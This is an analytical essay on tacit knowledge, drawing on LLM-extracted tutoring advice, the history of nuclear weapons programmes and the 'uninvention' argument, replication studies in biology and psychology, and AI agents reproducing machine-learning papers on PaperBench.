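Collins found out what Checkhov knew by interviewing the people who had watched him. Researchers can attempt something similar by giving a language model a record of what experts did. In a maths-tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o used 320 conversations with pupils in the first five years of school to turn experts' replies into steps for novices. The guide used for comparison came from interviews with four expert tutors. The researchers registered their plan in advance and analysed replies from 456 novices. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring it was.

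| Guidance given to novices | People | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Guide from expert interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The steps that GPT-4o drew from the conversations without a limit scored about half a point higher than the interview guide, so the experts' replies evidently contained something of value that was missing from the guide. But nearly all the gain was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. One of the model's steps was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which a novice can easily copy.

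In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and general advice from two college teaching websites worked about as well overall as the steps from the conversations, so the steps were hardly hidden expertise. They did produce more useful replies, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, which means the model had extracted some knowledge specific to maths tutoring. Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's scores, though less closely on usefulness than on caring. The study did not measure whether pupils learned more. The method also needed a capable model. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the extracted steps gave no improvement over no guidance.

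## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

GPT-4o could draw lessons from the expert tutors because their conversations with pupils were recorded. If the experts in a craft die without leaving such a record or training successors, their skill may be lost. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that even nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in this way. They were answering the common view that disarmament can never be permanent because nobody can unlearn how to make a bomb. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the article almost unchanged.

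MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the explicit knowledge will last, because textbooks and reports are so easy to copy that only a social catastrophe could destroy them all. But people lose skills that they don't practise, and can pass them on only by working alongside someone. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, anyone who then wanted them back would have the documents, and perhaps some old hardware, but the documents would not be complete instructions. They would have to reinvent the weapons, filling the gaps by trial and error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why that should be easier the second time. Similarly, archaeologists who make Stone Age flint tools believe they have recovered the skill, but can't be sure that they strike the flint as the original makers did.

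The argument depends on whether the documents really are insufficient. If they were enough, a gap of any length would make little difference.

### From 43 people to 3,000

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits at Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, five lectures on what physicists already knew. They had the basic idea of the bomb, and some thought the rest would be simple. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the design would be obvious once someone had produced the nuclear material. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn a colleague drew up plans for a laboratory of 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical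 staff of about 3,000.

MacKenzie and Spinardi take this growth as a sign of how much the explicit physics had left out. But some of it happened because the laboratory took on processing work that could have been done elsewhere. In 1944 the laboratory also had to abandon one of its main designs after measurements revealed an unexpected physical property. This was a gap in explicit knowledge, which researchers could fill by measurement and pass on in a report.

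Most of the hardest problems were in engineering, where the physicists had little experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists may simply have lacked explicit knowledge from other disciplines, such as metallurgy. They think the history suggests otherwise, but historians had not been trying to answer that question. Their best example is Geoffrey Taylor, a British scientist with long experience in a field the Los Alamos physicists knew less well. The physicists' early work on a central problem in that field was too formal and mathematical, and most of the simple intuitions that helped them understand the problem reportedly came from talking to Taylor.

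### What the designers could not write down

Between 1989 and 1991 the two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and its Californian rival, Livermore. The interviews covered only unclassified matters. Designers by then relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, so one might expect most of their knowledge to have become explicit.

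The designers disagreed. They said that even the best computer programs left out major pieces of physics, and they called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured power of an explosion was within 25 per cent of it. They needed judgement to know which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a good background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s by one estimate and about 70 by another. Designers also had to decide whether small nicks and scratches on components mattered, and those at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

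The designers had a reason to stress their judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and they could argue against a ban by saying that people can learn the craft only through testing. But the few who supported a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A bigger problem with the interview evidence is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Simpler designs tolerate more error, so their makers may need less judgement.

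An earlier pause in testing provides evidence that doesn't depend on the designers' opinion of themselves. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Interviewees recalled that staff came to trust their calculations more during the pause, especially as senior people left. Once testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how much ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on many in the stockpile. The staff had kept their programs and documents, but without test results they could not tell that the calculations were wrong.

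American testing has since stopped again. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at both laboratories say the reliability of the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement. They believe other experiments and computer simulations can build and test that judgement as nuclear explosions once did. Ray Kidder, who worked at Livermore, and the physicist Richard Garwin have disputed the managers' case.

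### Starting from someone else's design

If a good description were enough, countries that had one should have finished much sooner than the Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for the countries that came later:

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years taken | Significant contact with people from an earlier programme | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
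| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | None known | None known |

Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow, gave the Soviet designers a detailed description of an American bomb. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, someone questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton said that the stolen information did not substantially reduce the experimental work and that his team had to repeat the Americans' calculations.

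Britain had experienced people as well as information, since more than 20 members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They helped write a manual from memory in the hope of not having to repeat most of the work done there. They knew what the finished product should be, but often not how to make it. In 1944, planners expected the whole British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The team also changed the design twice, so the result was not a copy.

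China had Soviet advisers for a time, but the two weapons designers among them shared little of what they knew. Their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

These dates don't show how long it takes to learn to design a weapon, because every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. A country with less money or less urgency would take longer even with perfect instructions. The first tests of the later national programmes all seem to have worked, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as evidence against a strong version of their theory. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made that step faster than the Americans did. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most for a country's first weapon.

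Iraq's programme more closely resembles a well-funded group working from published text. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly and successfully, obtained relevant computer programs and bought much of the equipment they wanted from Western companies. By 1991, after about 15 years, they still had no weapon. A shortage of skilled people seriously weakened the programme, but Israel had also bombed a reactor that was probably meant to supply it, and other governments had intercepted some of its purchases. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to master it. A US official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". The account of Pakistan's programme comes from American officials talking about a secret programme, so it is weaker evidence than the Soviet and British histories.

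### Livermore's failures

Livermore is useful for comparison because it did not have to produce its own fissile material. The US government set it up in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had recorded, but few of them had designed a weapon. Los Alamos resented the new laboratory and its founder, Edward Teller, which sometimes made it hard to work together in person.

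Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos took pictures of it first. A test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected power, and the laboratory's first success came in March 1955.

Dennis uses the episode to show that well-trained people in the same country, with the same classified documents, could still fail for lack of tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and even an experienced team might have failed with its unusual designs. The Soviet and British teams began with a design that they knew had worked, and their first tests succeeded. The comparison suggests that Livermore struggled at least partly because it was trying something new.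 It also suggests that documents are more useful for repeating old work than for going beyond it, as frontier research tries to do.

### What MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded

They accepted that reinvention would be easier than invention in one important respect, because people would know that a bomb was possible. Before 1945 the Soviet government doubted that a bomb was worth the expense. Britain's test in 1952 made the task look more manageable to France, much as a visit to Moscow persuaded the Glasgow physicists that the Russian sapphire measurements were real. Anyone can learn from a newspaper that the bomb worked, and Burr (2003) recalls in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, testified in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off".

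People outside weapons laboratories also have relevant skills. The civil nuclear industry employs people who know how to handle nuclear materials and predict their behaviour, and other military work requires related expertise. A ban on nuclear weapons would leave many of these people in their jobs, so less skill would be lost than the example of a dead craft suggests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out simpler routes to a crude weapon. Every well-documented programme had wanted the beginnings of an arsenal, so the size and duration of those programmes may be a poor guide to the minimum effort needed. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had warned in the 1970s that a small group could build a crude weapon if it could get fissile material. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, according to which the work would probably go badly without people experienced in the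 particular techniques. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, adds that South Africa had taken short cuts to some extent.

These concessions make the claim much weaker than the word "uninvention" suggests. The need for tacit knowledge would slow a return to nuclear weapons, which might give other countries time to notice. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that lasting disarmament would also require control of fissile material and a change in what states want. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops this into a framework for "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, including its materials and institutions. The erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that framework.

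### Three physicists and the open literature

In the spring of 1964, thirty years before the uninvention article, Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to nuclear secrets could design a weapon. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the declassified documents describe the participants as "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons".

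According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the experiment began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use published sources and unclassified computing support but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three. Because the participants worked part-time, this amounted to three person-years of effort.

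They finished their report in December 1966. In April 1967 the design went through what the laboratory called a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them afterwards that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

The Nth Country experiment is strong evidence against the idea that only members of a weapons laboratory could produce a workable design. It also shows how much difference the published record can make. The wartime physicists had more people and more experience, but Dobson and his colleagues knew that a bomb was possible and had 20 more years of literature. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention such exercises, including designs by students and by scientists waiting for clearance, but argue that a design on paper is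 a small part of the job. The Nth Country report assumed that the imaginary country would have laboratories, factories and fissile material, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could make the parts or get them to work together. Most of the Soviet and British problems had been in that kind of work.

The participants also drew on their training as physicists. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory chose its postdoctoral researchers strictly, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had spent years learning from other physicists how to judge a calculation or recognise a promising approach. Their success shows how much trained scientists could learn from published text, and an untrained reader would have learned less from it.

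Outsiders cannot check how well the experiment kept the two kinds of knowledge apart. The participants worked at a weapons laboratory, and their report lists possible security leaks both there and in the open literature. The government has withheld the details, along with the full reading list and the main conclusions. The public has to rely on officials' statements that the design was workable and on what the participants remember Frank telling them.

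Frank did not think the experiment had disproved the importance of experience. In briefings afterwards, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding.

### A lost material and its recovery

The United States has since lost and recovered the ability to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some of its warheads. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the facility. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency now responsible for the stockpile, later needed more Fogbank to refurbish an ageing warhead, the W76.

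The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material failed its final tests. The agency made the problem a top priority that September, and its next attempt failed too. In 2008 it found a process that worked. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how well the government had managed the refurbishment and put the extra cost at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

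They said the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make FOGBANK because it had kept few records and almost all the staff with expertise had left. The agency denied this in a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had never forgotten the recipe but had needed to rebuild production from nothing, and that the loss of experienced staff had made this harder. It also said the new material was at least as good as the old.

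In both accounts, the departure of experienced people caused trouble, but they differ on whether the written recipe survived. If the auditors are right that the records were poor, some of the lost knowledge could have been written down. The auditors also thought the agency might have avoided the delay by following its own risk management plan, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the auditors had found bad management, not a lack of technical expertise. The watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico concluded in *Curating the Stockpile* that the agency had only needed to give the work some emphasis. The group had a reason to play down the loss, because supporters of new warheads had used the episode to make their case.

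Fogbank is therefore a modest example of uninvention. The gap lasted less than 20 years, and the agency could draw on the rest of the American weapons complex to recover what it had lost. Two generations without one would be a harder test. But the episode fits Dennis's view that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a "show stopper". He expects a programme without it to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He thinks the delay is worth having because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

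Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has criticised the uninvention argument. He says that the knowledge is spread across many specialities, and that it changes more than it vanishes. The evidence supports his first point, since machinists, chemists, programmers and designers each know different things and are unlikely all to disappear at once. Fogbank fits the second, because the agency ended up with a new production line and new staff rather than restoring the old ones. But change can do harm if nobody notices it. After the pause in testing that began in 1958, the laboratories still had plenty of specialists, but their confident judgements were wrong.

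### What a machine can get from the public record

MacKenzie and Spinardi also described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. This was reasonable in 1995, because many developers built such machines from rules that experts had to state. The designer who gave up on his textbook could not have written such rules. But a language model learns grammar without being given the rules, and it might learn some of the designer's judgement in the same way, from a long record of his decisions and their results.

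But that record is not public. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) describes a classified library of notebooks, blueprints and other papers that the laboratory's staff are digitising. A model trained on published text therefore lacks much of the explicit knowledge and the test results that designers used to correct their judgement.

A model's main advantage is breadth of knowledge. Los Alamos had to bring in one specialist after another because its physicists did not know enough about other fields, and some of what they needed was probably already in print. Dobson and his colleagues spent much of their three years finding and combining scattered publications, the part of their work most like pretraining. Reading about a process, however, does not give a model the equipment, the fissile material or the experience of making the process work, and the lack of these caused most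 of the delays in the national programmes.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also assumed that tacit knowledge dies with its holders, but developers can copy a trained model's parameters like any other file. A skill that a model acquires through practice will therefore outlast the people who trained it, even if nobody ever puts it into words. Without a test, it is harder to know whether the model has acquired the skill correctly. Dobson and Selden believed that their design was credible, but they learned that it would have worked only when an experienced weapons designer told them.

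## Attempts to replicate published experiments

Unlike Dobson and Selden, researchers in most sciences can check a claim by replication, which means repeating a study to see whether the result appears again. Several large groups have done this systematically since about 2010, and many of the results they tested did not reappear. A replication can fail for at least four reasons, including know-how that the paper leaves out, and each has different implications for a model trained on the original paper.

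The original result may be false, perhaps because the researchers made an error or reported only the analysis that worked. In that case the model has learned something untrue, and more detail about the method would not help. Other papers that cast doubt on the result would be more useful.

A replication of a true result can also fail by chance, because samples vary. Researchers often choose a sample large enough to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the published size. One in five such replications will fail even if the original paper is entirely right, and in those cases what the model learned from the paper is still correct.

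An attempt to replicate an experiment may fail because the paper leaves out a detail, such as how hard to stir, or because the replicators lack a skill, such as judging how much grease to put on a thread. A model that learned from the paper would also lack the missing detail, though it might find it in another document or guess it from similar protocols. If the replicators lack a skill, a model could know everything published about the experiment and still be unable to help them complete it.

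A single failed replication rarely shows why it failed, but researchers running a large project can look for patterns. Larger samples should help if the problem is chance, fuller instructions if the paper left something out, and more experienced laboratories if the replicators lacked skill. None of these changes should help if the original result was false.

### Designing an experiment from a paper

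The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, chose 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, nearly all of them in *Nature*, *Cell*, *Science* and their sister journals. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not write a complete protocol for any of the experiments without asking the original authors for more information. Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications, but 99 needed a moderate number or more.

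In one of the easier cases, the paper lacked catalogue numbers for materials and the cell density at a key step. In one of the hardest, the paper omitted the number of cells injected into each mouse, the measurement days and the method for calculating the results. Nearly all of this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because the original experimenters could have written it down.

When asked for help years later, the original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments. For 32 per cent they gave no help or did not reply. One author answered a request for details by saying that "a standard procedure was used". A model trained on a field's literature might be able to identify the standard procedure, but the two breast-tissue groups also thought they were following the same procedure, and they were not.

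The replicators finished only 50 of the experiments:

| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Chosen | 193 |
| Plan submitted for peer review | 97 |
| Plan accepted | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Finished | 50 |

The organisers abandoned some of the 143 unfinished experiments because they could not get the materials, and dropped others early to save money for those further along, so most of the 143 are not failed replications. One agreement to share a piece of DNA was still unfinished after more than a year, so the replicators made the DNA themselves. The whole process took nearly four years per paper on average, and each finished experiment cost about $53,000.

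The 76 experiments that started are better evidence of what laboratories can do with written instructions. By then the laboratories had a full protocol that experts had reviewed, and often the original materials. They still had to change the protocol in 51 of the experiments, and could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those.

In one case, the experimenters gave mice glowing cancer cells so they could start treatment once the glow reached a set brightness. The mice became ill, but the experimenters could not detect any glow. They selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, and completed the experiment. In another case, too few cells switched on an added gene, and the team gave up after obtaining new materials and trying changes the original authors suggested. The replicators may have lacked a skill, the original authors may have forgotten to mention something,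 or the cells may never have behaved as the paper described.

### Why the effects shrank

The finished experiments produced much weaker results than the originals. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, compared them using a standard measure of effect size:

d = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) / standard deviation

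For the 97 positive effects that the team could compare using d, the effect size in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual samples vary), the median fell by 85 per cent, from 2.96 in the original papers to 0.43 in the replications. Only 42 of the 97 replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, meaning one that would seldom arise by luck if the treatment did nothing. If the original papers had been right about the effects, about 87 per cent of the replications should have done so, and chance would have caused about 13 failures in every 100 rather than the 57 that occurred.

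The small size of the original experiments probably explains part of the drop. The median effect came from only eight samples. In a simple comparison of four treated and four untreated samples, a difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if d is above about 1.7. If the true value is 1, every significant result exaggerates it by at least 70 per cent, however skilled the experimenter is. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, and therefore exaggerated ones. A replication designed to detect an effect of the published size may then be too small to detect the real effect.

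The original experimenters also reported few precautions against bias in the 15 animal experiments. They reported assigning animals to groups at random in only one experiment and blinding in none. Blinding means keeping the people who take measurements from knowing which animals had the treatment.

Errington and colleagues found no consistent link between a replication's success and whether the original authors gave good clarifications or shared their materials. Success also didn't consistently depend on whether a commercial laboratory or a university facility did the work. If missing details were the main problem, replications should have gone better when the original authors helped. This evidence is limited because the replicators had probably already abandoned many of the experiments for which they got the least help. But it suggests that missing details mostly affected whether anyone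 could attempt an experiment, and that exaggeration in the original papers did more to determine the result.

In 79 per cent of cases, the replication found an effect in the same direction as the original, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Effects that were larger in the originals also tended to be larger in the replications. A model that learned from the original papers would therefore get the order of the effects partly right, though their sizes would be badly wrong.

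### Filling the gaps without the authors

A model that has only the paper cannot ask the authors questions, and the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative deliberately put laboratories in a similar position. Neves, Carneiro and colleagues (2020) explain in *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* that it aimed to repeat at least 60 experiments from Brazilian articles published over 20 years. The organisers copied the method from each article into a form and left blanks where the article gave no details. They gave the form to three laboratories without naming the article or revealing its result, and each laboratory filled in the blanks using its own judgement. Reviewers who had seen the article checked the completed plans.

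*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) reports that 56 laboratories completed 143 of 180 planned replications. Each experiment used a colour test of whether cells are alive and active, a measurement of gene activity using PCR, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents, all common methods. A committee that could not see the results accepted 90 of the completed replications as valid, covering 45 experiments. It rejected the others mainly because the laboratory had departed too far from its plan, misjudged what counted as an independent sample, or used too few samples.

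Between 20 and 44 per cent of the experiments replicated, depending on the definition of success. The typical difference between two groups was 80 per cent in the original articles and 8 per cent in the replications. Measurements also varied much more in the replications, which made real effects harder to detect. But chance explains few of the failures, because the share of experiments with a significant result in the same direction rose only from 20 to 26 per cent when the organisers counted just those with enough data to overcome this variation.

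In the cancer project, where many of the original authors helped, the share was about 40 per cent. Their help may be one reason for the gap, but the projects also differed in their fields, laboratories and choice of experiments.

When several laboratories repeated the same experiment, their results varied a good deal, even though they had started from the same description. Some of this variation must come from how people filled gaps in the description and carried out the work. But the original results differed more from the replications than the replications did from one another, most clearly in the maze experiments. The organisers take this as a sign of selective reporting and similar problems in the original articles. It could also mean that the original laboratories did something important that none of the articles mentioned, so none of the replicators knew to do it.

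The evidence on whether a team's skill affected its results is mixed. Teams whose members had been publishing for longer found slightly stronger effects, but teams with more publications found effects that had shrunk more from the published ones, and either pattern could be a coincidence. Almost all the laboratories departed from their own plans, usually because the cells or animals did not behave as expected. After releasing their first results, the organisers found errors in how they had compiled the data and had to revise 26 of the 143 replications.

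Researchers could recognise some of the unreliable results from a description. Before the replications began, 70 researchers read summaries of the experiments and estimated how likely each was to replicate. They were too optimistic overall, but the experiments they rated as more likely to replicate tended to do better. A model might learn to make similar distinctions without knowing anything the original authors left out.

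### Psychology with expert advice

Psychology researchers have tested directly whether expert advice would make failed replications succeed. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported in 2015 that 36 of 97 published findings had replicated. Critics replied that the replicators had designed some of the studies badly. Before 11 of the replications, the original authors had raised concerns that the replicators did not resolve, and only one of those 11 succeeded.

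Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, returned to ten of the 11. They revised each protocol to meet the concerns, then sent it to expert reviewers, who in many cases had done the original research. One team recruited students at elite universities instead of online workers, because the scenarios might mean more to them. Another changed its comparison pictures from caterpillars to frogs. Laboratories then ran both the 2015 protocol and the revised one, with 13,955 participants in all. The team measured each effect as a correlation, for which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

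| | Median correlation | Statistically significant in the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 | 10 of 10 |
| 2015 replications | 0.11 | 1 of 10 |
| New replications with the 2015 protocol | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
| New replications with the revised protocol | 0.05 | 2 of 10 |

Expert revision raised the correlations by an average of 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and an average improvement of more than about 0.05 is unlikely. The samples were large enough that about nine of the ten revised replications should have succeeded if the original findings had been right.

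The most promising case was a study of people's willingness to make up after a conflict. The original study found a correlation of 0.27. The replicators found 0.02 with the 2015 protocol and 0.09 with a revised protocol, for which they wrote and tested a new scenario that students would find easier to relate to. In a study of racial attitudes, however, the revised protocol produced an effect in the wrong direction. With ten studies, one or two such differences could easily be luck. Researchers who bet on the outcomes expected about three in ten studies to replicate with either protocol, and their bets were almost unrelated to which ones did.

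These results are strong evidence against the idea that the replications failed because of mistakes an expert could have pointed out. They do not show that expertise is useless. Many Labs 5 did not compare experts with beginners, because the 2015 replicators were already competent researchers who had prepared carefully. If the original findings were false, no advice could have made them appear. The reviewers also gave their advice in writing, so the experiment could not test any skill they were unable to describe.

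*No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* (2020) comes closer to testing skill itself. It covers 100 replications from five projects in which many laboratories ran the same psychology study. In four of the projects, a measure of the researchers' expertise did not predict the size of the effect they found. In the fifth, the more experienced researchers found effects closer to zero. Professional standing is only a rough guide to experimental skill, and skill cannot strengthen an effect that doesn't exist. But if hidden skill usually explained failed replications in psychology, the more expert laboratories should have succeeded more often.

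### Disagreements that laboratories traced

Missing details cause some disagreements, as they did for the breast-tissue groups. In *A long journey to reproducible results* (2017), Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips describe how their three American laboratories, which study ageing in nematode worms, at first got different lifespans from what they thought was the same experiment. One reason was that one laboratory counted a worm's age from hatching, while others counted from when the egg was laid. A reader who doesn't know that there are two ways to count won't notice if a paper gives a lifespan in days without specifying the starting point.

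Finding this detail required people willing to compare exactly what they did. A model could help by listing ways two laboratories might differ, but someone would still have to check each one.

After a replication fails, it is easy to find a plausible explanation. In the cancer project, the reviewers of one plan did not object to replacing some of the original cells with different cells from the same type of cancer. When the effect did not appear, reviewers suggested that the change of cells might be the reason. They also questioned the timing of one experiment, although it matched the original. Such suggestions may be right, but they are guesses until someone repeats the experiment with the suspected detail changed. A model that reads only the discussion after a failure will find many explanations that nobody has tested.

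### Machine-learning papers without the code

In machine learning, an experiment consists of running a program, so manual skill hardly matters. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff reports that he tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using the authors' code, and succeeded with 162, or 63.5 per cent. That is far more than the cancer replicators could have attempted from the papers alone, but Raff, an experienced reader, could not reproduce the other 93.

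Raff succeeded more often with papers that were easy to read, had fewer equations per page, stated their hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training begins), and relied more on experiments than on theory. Among the papers whose authors he contacted with questions, he succeeded with 85 per cent when they replied and 4 per cent when they did not. The replies may not explain the whole difference, because authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers. Raff also did much of the work himself, so some of the failures may reflect the limits of one person's knowledge. AI systems can now attempt this kind of reconstruction, so his success rate is a historical baseline rather than a current limit.

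### The experiments nobody published

Replicators start with an experiment that somebody thought worth publishing. Researchers leave many other experiments unpublished because the expected effect did not appear, and these missing results are a second gap in what a model can read.

Errington and colleagues cite a comparison that gives some idea of the extent of selective publication. In a sample of ordinary articles, 4 per cent of the main results were negative, compared with 56 per cent in registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before the results are known. Selective publication may not explain the whole difference, because researchers may use registered reports to test more doubtful ideas. Errington and colleagues also cite an estimate that only 26 per cent of the animals used in life-science experiments ever contribute to published data.

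Suppose 40 laboratories test a drug that does nothing. By the usual standard, about one of them will find a significant benefit by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, readers will see one success and no failures, just as they would if a single laboratory had tested a drug that worked. They cannot tell the two cases apart by reading the paper more carefully, because the evidence they would need is in the other 39 laboratories' unpublished results.

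Failed experiments can also be valuable training data. In the 2016 study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a program trained partly on unpublished failures chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. Its choices worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those of experienced chemists. A program trained only on successful attempts would have had little way of learning to tell conditions that work from those that fail. The chemists did not do much worse, perhaps because they remembered their own failures. The program was small and had one narrow task, so the result does not show how much a language model would gain from similar records.

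Bisht and colleagues conclude more broadly that a model trained on successful research cannot learn when to abandon a hypothesis. They cite a 2025 study in which language models working on simulated discoveries could extend known results but consistently failed to notice evidence that an earlier idea was wrong. This weakness may have had other causes, and newer models may not share it. A model can also gather data from its own failed trials, but in fields where each trial is slow, it depends much more on what laboratories choose to release.

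Replication projects have begun to release some of this material. The team replicating cancer studies put its protocols, data and records online. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers the 11 papers for which the team had an accepted plan but could not finish the replication. For four of those papers, the team started experiments but stopped with no results to report.

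## Tests of language models rebuilding results from papers

Researchers now give AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work on their own, much the same task Raff set himself. An agent gets a paper without its code, then writes and runs its own program, and the testers compare the output with the paper's results. An agent may fail because the paper left something out, the agent made a mistake, or the published result contains an error.

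### PaperBench

OpenAI released the best-known of these tests in April 2025. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, chose 20 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had singled out the year before. For each paper, one of its authors helped write a marking scheme made up of small requirements that a program either meets or doesn't. There are 8,316 requirements in all. Some concern whether the code correctly implements a step, others whether that step runs, and others whether the result matches the paper's. In effect, the score is:

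score = weight of the requirements met / weight of all requirements

Agents were allowed to search the web but not to look at the authors' code. When an agent finished, the testers ran its program again on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in. Another language model then graded the work, because a person would have needed tens of hours for each paper.

In the main test the best agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent, which rose to 24.4 per cent when the testers stopped it from finishing early. Eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning also tried to rebuild the results of some of the papers. On three papers their best attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. The model was ahead at first, but it hardly improved after the first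 hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since it counts only the best of three attempts and they could use AI assistants.

The agents had slightly more than published text to work from, because the testers gave them notes in which the original authors clarified their papers. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 8,921 PaperBench requirements against the text of 23 papers and found that the text alone fully specified only 45.4 per cent of them, and 37.3 per cent of those about writing code. Missing hyperparameters accounted for about a quarter of the gaps.

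### Scores in 2026

Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, published the highest recent scores in August 2026. They are for PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the test in which the judge reads the code but nobody checks whether it produces the right results. The table also includes o1's score from 2025.

| Model | Code-Dev score (%) |
|---|---|
| o1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 |
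| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 |

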